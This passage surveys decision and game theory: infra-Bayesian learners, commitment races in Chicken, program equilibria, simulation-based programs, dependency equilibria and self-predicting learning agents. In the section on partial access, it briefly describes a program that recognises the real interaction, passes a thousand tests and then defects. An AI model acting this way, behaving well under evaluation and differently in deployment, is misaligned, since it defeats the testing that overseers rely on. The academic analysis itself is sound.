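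A well-known objection to EDT illustrates an odd side effect of the translation. An agent can go left for a payoff of 0.4 or right for 0.5. It is 99.9% sure that it will go left, with a 0.1% chance that a cosmic ray scrambles its reasoning and sends it right, for a payoff of 0. An agent that follows EDT goes left, because going right would be evidence that the cosmic ray had struck.

Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent uses the same probabilities and the highest possible payoff is 1. Going left is worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006, and going right is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999. The agent goes right, but for a bad reason, because nearly all of the 0.999 is a reward for doing something unexpected. It would get much the same reward for any other unlikely act, however harmful.

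To avoid this, the hypothesis must leave the agent's own choice open. It can contain one distribution in which the agent almost certainly means to go left and another in which it almost certainly means to go right, each with a 0.1% chance that a cosmic ray reverses the choice. The worst cases are then 0.4006 for left and 0.5005 for right, so the agent goes right because its worst case is better there.

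These replies explain why a contradiction should have the highest value, but not how the agent knows which combinations are contradictory. In Newcomb's problem, someone still has to put the link between the forecast and the action into the hypothesis, just as someone has to decide where to draw a strategy-dependent node in a game tree. Kosoy answers that a learner could discover the link by playing repeatedly, so the force of the critics' objection depends on how well such learners turn out to work.

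### The first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds either $10 or nothing. The agent compares policies that take one box with different probabilities. Taking one box is the best policy if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it, and earned the best possible average reward.

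This test provides little evidence on whether worst-case reasoning can replace dependence on policy. The programmers gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They also wrote the forecast's dependence on *p* directly into the agent's model and didn't use Nirvana. Any method that compares whole policies using the right model would have found the same answer. Writing the dependence in directly does let the agent randomise, and the paper reports that it also chose optimally in Death in Damascus, where the best policy is a coin toss.

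The experiments in which the agent does learn have no predictor. In one, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines that pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which is which. In a risky world, the better machine also occasionally costs 1,000. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent uses no such probability. The table shows each agent's median *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best policy for the true world.

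| Chance of a risky world | Bayesian's prior for a risky world | Bayesian's median regret | Infra-Bayesian's median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

With a badly wrong prior, the Bayesian agent suffered a catastrophic loss in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. But when nearly every world was safe, the infra-Bayesian agent kept avoiding the better machine, and its median regret was about 100 times that of a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior.

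## What happens when several agents' policies are evidence for one another?

In the predictor problems so far, only one agent chose a policy. The predictor's response to each policy was fixed, so the agent could compare its policies by their payoffs. If the predictor is another agent that is also choosing a policy, neither can take the other's response as fixed.

### Two drivers who both want to go first

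In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn, 2007) uses these payoffs, with driver A's first in each cell.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and expects a payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67.

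Suppose B can read A's policy and chooses the best response to it. If A would swerve, B goes straight and A gets 2. If A would go straight, B swerves and A gets 7. A's ex ante optimal policy is therefore to go straight, as a Stackelberg leader would.

If B also chooses a policy in advance and won't adjust it, A no longer has a single best policy. A should swerve if B will go straight, and go straight if B will swerve. If both drivers adopt the policy that works best against someone who adjusts, they will crash and get 0.

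Perhaps each driver should think harder about whether to commit at all. Suppose each can either commit to going straight or wait and respond to the other's policy. If both wait, neither has a policy to respond to, and they play the third equilibrium.

| | B waits | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4.67, 4.67 | 2, 7 |
| A commits | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

These payoffs have the same ranking as before, so deciding whether to commit is itself a game of Chicken. If both drivers randomise in equilibrium, each commits with probability 7/13 and has an expected payoff of only about 3.23. They crash about 31% of the time, compared with 11% if neither could commit.

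This happens because the drivers want different things. If their payoffs matched in every cell, each could choose its part of the best combination, and a problem could arise only if several combinations tied for best.

### Choosing before looking

Demski argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that this problem is central to updateless decision theory (UDT), which has an agent choose its whole policy in advance. An updateless agent has an advantage over agents that update, since it can bully them in Chicken or refuse to give in to bullies. But two updateless agents are like people who write down their decisions without seeing each other's, which Demski considers a poor way to coordinate.

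Each agent wants to know how the other's policy responds to its own, but also wants to settle its own policy first. Planning for every policy the other might have takes more thought than choosing an action, yet a policy that others are meant to adapt to has to be ready early and simple enough to predict. Agents therefore have a reason to commit before they have thought things through, which Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

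An agent that chooses early gives up evidence about which equilibrium it is in. Suppose that in some town, drivers heading north always yield. Anyone who has driven there knows this and can respond to it. An updateless agent, however, chooses its policy before consulting its experience. It could adopt the policy of following whatever custom it finds, much as the agent with the urn adjusts its forecasts to the balls already drawn. But this policy is good only if the other drivers have adopted a similar one, and the agent has to judge from its prior whether they have.

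The agents may not share a prior either. Harsanyi's method requires all the players' beliefs to come from a common prior. Demski finds this reasonable for a single agent coordinating its own responses, but sees no reason why two agents that set aside everything they have learned would have the same beliefs. People have similar beliefs largely because they have long experience of the same world.

Agents could get the missing evidence by learning to predict each other over many rounds, real or imagined, but they could then also reward and punish each other for earlier rounds. According to the *folk theorem*, such a repeated game has equilibria with almost any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. The agents still have to select one of these equilibria, and many are bad for everyone.

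More computing power can be a handicap in the game of Chicken, because the player that can work out the other's choice is the one that adapts to it. One commenter on the post believed that thinking longer could not make an agent exploitable, and described an agent that searches for proofs about how its own action affects the outcome. Another commenter imagined a human playing Chicken against this agent when it has vastly more computing power. The human should go straight, because the agent will work this out and swerve. The first commenter agreed that the agent would swerve.

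Another commenter thought that decision theorists could and should solve more of the problem than UDT does, but not all of it, because multiplayer games have no best player. Somebody else explained that when a game has several Nash equilibria, no strategy is best against everybody, because the best choice depends on which equilibrium the other players aim for. Demski grants this but still finds it unsatisfactory. A single agent that is unsure about its environment has a best policy given its uncertainty, but Nash equilibrium doesn't give players a comparable policy, because it assumes that they somehow know which equilibrium they are in.

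One reply to Demski was that game theory applies no matter how players reason, even to the side-blotched lizard, whose three mating variants may not reason at all. That is a fair description of an equilibrium, but it doesn't help an agent that does reason choose between two equilibria.

### Programs that read each other

The drivers might do better if each could see the other's policy and make its own policy depend on what it saw. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before it outputs an action. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

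In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Spohn's payoffs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both players get 2. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other program defects. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

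Tennenholtz proves more generally that program equilibria can achieve any payoffs the players could get by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least what the others could hold it to. The programs play the agreed actions if their texts match, and otherwise punish the player who deviated. In Chicken, a driver can hold the other to 2 by going straight, so (6, 6), (7, 2) and (2, 7) are all possible equilibrium payoffs. Letting programs read each other therefore makes more outcomes stable but doesn't determine which one occurs.

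Two drivers may crash even when both are aiming for (6, 6). If one of their programs contains an extra space, each program treats the other as a deviation and punishes it by going straight.

Programs that look for proofs about each other's behaviour are less sensitive to wording. One such program searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When it plays against a copy of itself, the reasoning seems circular, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other does.

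Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, resolves this. If a formal system can prove that a statement is true if provable, the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length applies, so the copies do cooperate if the limit is high enough, and the circular dependence between policy and evidence helps them.

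*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that this program defects against its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. The original program never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it must be the one that defects. Its mirror image cooperates and gets the worst payoff.

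The outcomes of some pairings are still unknown. One program in Duclaux and colleagues' collection cooperates with every opponent except one particular program. It cooperates with the proof-seeking program, but nobody knows whether the proof-seeking program can prove this within its limit. It would have to prove that the other program's search fails, which may take longer than the search itself.

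### Programs that run each other

A program can also find out what another will do by running it. But if two programs each start by running the other, the first runs a copy of the second, which runs a copy of the first, and so on without end. Tennenholtz avoids this by allowing only programs without loops. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allows any program but reduces a player's payoff slightly for every step its program takes, and gives nothing to a player whose program never halts.

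*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows how programs can safely simulate each other. With a small probability ε, each program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the result, like the "tit for tat" strategy in a repeated game. When two such programs play each other, each simulation has a chance ε of being the last. At ε = 5%, they run 19 nested simulations on average before one cooperates without simulating, and every program in the chain then copies that choice. A program that always defects against this one has an expected payoff of 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1, instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating.

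With three players, a program that tries to simulate both of the others starts 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 new simulations on average, and each of those may start more. The chance that the process ever ends is then at most 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5%.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by having each program draw a random depth, then run the other programs with random inputs altered so that they draw lower depths. If all the programs share a source of randomness, they can achieve almost every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can, as well as outcomes in which the players coordinate their random choices.

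In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates can split 30 gold pieces equally, but this split is not an equilibrium if their programs rely on simulation and have no shared randomness. If pirate 1 or pirate 2 defects alone, that pirate gets 14 pieces instead of 10. The other two can hold the defector to 9, but only if both hire a lawyer at the same time. A pirate's program can defect only when it has drawn a high simulation depth, and the others notice only if they have drawn a higher one. To deter defection, pirates 1 and 2 would each have to look one step deeper than the other at least three times in four, at every depth, which is impossible however the finite depths are drawn.

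Simulation can also run in only one direction. Suppose player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 then either returns $4 or keeps everything. If player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulated player returns $4, player 2 gains by keeping everything a quarter of the time. Player 1 then sends the money with probability 0.75, and player 2 earns $3 on average when it arrives. That averages $2.25 overall, compared with $2 if player 2 always returned $4. If player 1 requires two independent simulations to return $4, player 2 cannot average more than $2, however often it keeps everything.

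These constructions all assume that a player can't override its program after submitting it, and that the others read or run the actual program that will choose its move. So the players have already made the kind of commitment a Stackelberg leader needs, but they still have to agree on which outcome their programs should enforce.

### When others see only part of a policy

In practice, players usually have less access to each other. Duclaux and colleagues give each program only a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, whatever information its program receives, the player could replace that program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. If both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria without randomisation produce the same outcomes as in the original game, so both players defect in the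 Prisoner's Dilemma.

Even a lot of information can be useless for this reason. Suppose an opponent has tested a program on a thousand inputs, but the program can recognise the real interaction because it differs from all of them. The program can then pass every test and still defect in the real interaction.

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass's *translucent players*, such as the two firms whose plans to sue each other might leak, have another kind of partial access to each other's policies. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma intend to cooperate, and a switch to defecting leaks with probability ε and makes the other defect too, switching is worth 3(1 − ε) + ε = 3 − 2ε. This is no better than the 2 they get from cooperating if ε is at least one half. Neither player has to read the other's whole policy, but each needs a belief about how the other would respond to a leak.

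That belief matters more in Chicken. Suppose both drivers intend to swerve. A driver who switches to going straight gets 7 if the other doesn't find out. If the other would find out and go straight too, that could deter the switch, but the other would then get 0 instead of the 2 from swerving. If each driver expects the other to respond to a leak by swerving, the risk of a leak won't deter either of them from switching. Translucency doesn't select an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma either, because two players who both intend to defect have no reason to switch unless they expect the other to reward cooperation.

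Duclaux and colleagues also test which equilibria a population would reach. They use a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation is worth 2 and mutual defection 0, and eight programs that see each other completely. In some equilibria the players are certain to cooperate, and in others they are certain to defect. In one other equilibrium, the players both cooperate with probability 11/18.

They then simulate populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Every starting population they tried ended in full cooperation, except in the simulations with ten programs, where 97.5% did. Less transparency generally led to less cooperation, both in the best equilibrium and in the one the population reached.

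Here the competition between programs, rather than the reasoning of any one player, selects an equilibrium, and the result depends on which programs are available. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a fairly easy case, because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, whereas two drivers in Chicken disagree about which of them should yield.

### Dependency equilibria

Spohn takes a different approach, which doesn't require anybody to see a policy. In a Nash equilibrium, the players' actions are independent of each other. A *dependency equilibrium* is a probability distribution over combinations of actions, and it may include correlations between the players. The value of an action *a* to a player is

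Σ P(*b* | *a*) × *u*(*a*, *b*),

where the sum runs over the other player's actions *b*. The distribution is an equilibrium if every action that a player takes with positive probability has the highest value by this measure. This is the rule of evidential decision theory, applied to every player at once.

Joint cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 98.98%, both defect with probability 1%, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 0.01%. A player who cooperates can be almost certain that the other does too, and expects a payoff of nearly 2. A player who defects expects (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.01) / 1.01, or about 1.02. As the probability of joint defection shrinks to zero and the probabilities of the mixed outcomes shrink faster, the two expected payoffs approach 2 and 1, so cooperating remains better.

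The definition needs such a limit because the probabilities given defection are undefined when a player never defects. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) mentions a slightly stricter definition for these borderline cases, under which some Nash equilibria are no longer dependency equilibria.

Weaker correlations can also produce equilibria. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the two outcomes where only one player cooperates has probability 1/8. Whichever action a player takes, the other takes the same action with probability 3/4. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, and defecting has an expected payoff of 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5, so neither action is better than the other.

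Correlation alone isn't enough to support cooperation. In Robert Aumann's older concept of *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator draws a combination of actions and tells each player only its own part. As *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains, a player deciding whether to disobey considers only what the new action would cause, not what it would reveal about the other player, so defecting is always better. The paper also extends dependency equilibria to games with private information.

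Since the players act separately, the correlation between their actions needs an explanation. Spohn had shelved the idea for years because it seemed to require each action to cause the other. The proposed explanation is a common cause. Each player's beliefs and desires cause its action, and the two players' states of mind may have influenced each other long before they choose. *Dependency Equilibria*, a later manuscript by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, gives the example of two criminals who have long committed crimes together. Their expectations about each other are already entangled when the police put them in separate cells. They can break this entanglement and defect, or maintain it and cooperate.

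This explains how the actions could be correlated, but it doesn't show that a player should treat the correlation as a reason to act, since the gene in the smoking lesion problem is a common cause too. A follower of CDT can accept the whole history of the two criminals and still defect, because defecting now won't change what the other criminal does. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situation*, tries to answer this by including the agent's own decision situation in the agent's causal picture of the world. The same argument is meant to justify taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so two-boxers are unlikely to accept it.

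Selecting an equilibrium is also harder with dependency equilibria, because every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium and there are usually many others. Spohn and colleagues acknowledge that the selection problem is even more pressing here than for Nash equilibria. Suppose two players get 2 each if both say "high", 1 each if both say "low", and nothing if their answers differ. In one dependency equilibrium, each player is sure that the other will say the opposite of whatever she says. She then expects nothing from either answer, so she has no reason to prefer one, and the two answers never match.

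Players could rule out any equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this would leave only mutual cooperation. In Chicken, the dependency equilibria include one where both drivers swerve and each gets 6. The most they can both get is 5.25 in a correlated equilibrium and 4.67 in a Nash equilibrium. But the rule would also keep the equilibria with payoffs (7, 2) and (2, 7), because no other equilibrium is better for both drivers than either of these, so each driver could still insist on the one it prefers.

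### Agents that predict themselves

Spohn's players start with correlated beliefs. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that could learn such beliefs. An ordinary Bayesian learner has hypotheses about its environment and treats its own policy as separate. These agents instead have hypotheses about whole "universes" that include the agent itself, so they predict their own actions as well as their observations.

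If an agent like this and another agent have acted alike in the past, perhaps because both come from the same base model, its own choice is evidence about what the other will do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy, it expects the copy to make the same choice and therefore cooperates. It doesn't need access to the copy's code, only a record of past interactions and a suitable prior.

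Finding that prior is difficult. A Bayesian agent reliably learns to make accurate predictions if its prior gives the true universe positive probability, a condition called having a *grain of truth*. With two learners, this condition is circular. Suppose each agent works out its best policy using a list of policies the other might have. The first agent's best policy may not be on the second agent's list. Adding it changes the second agent's beliefs and possibly its best policy, which may then be missing from the first agent's list. Adding that policy can change the first agent's best policy again, and so on.

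The agents need a set of hypotheses that includes the agents who reason with it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prediction method with this property exists, even when the hypotheses include every universe that a computer could simulate. The prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. Two similar agents can be described more briefly than two unrelated ones, so the agents expect some similarity from the start.

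If the grain-of-truth condition holds, the agents' behaviour comes close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal given that agent's beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. Under further conditions, the agents approach an *embedded equilibrium*, in which they respond well to the actual similarities among them. Classical Bayesian learners with a grain of truth instead come close to a Nash equilibrium in repeated games.

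This answers part of Demski's complaint, because these agents learn about each other from experience. But they learn by updating, so they give up the bully's advantage of choosing a policy first. An agent can also forecast accurately what will happen and still be wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Like the gambler who always bet on green, it may never try the action that would have shown its beliefs to be wrong.

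How much self-prediction helps with selection depends on how similar the agents are. If two identical copies play Chicken, each expects the other to do whatever it does. Each therefore expects a crash if it goes straight and a payoff of 6 if it swerves, so both swerve. If the agents are unrelated and one has learned from early experience that the other never swerves, its best response is to keep swerving, which gives it 2 and the other agent 7.
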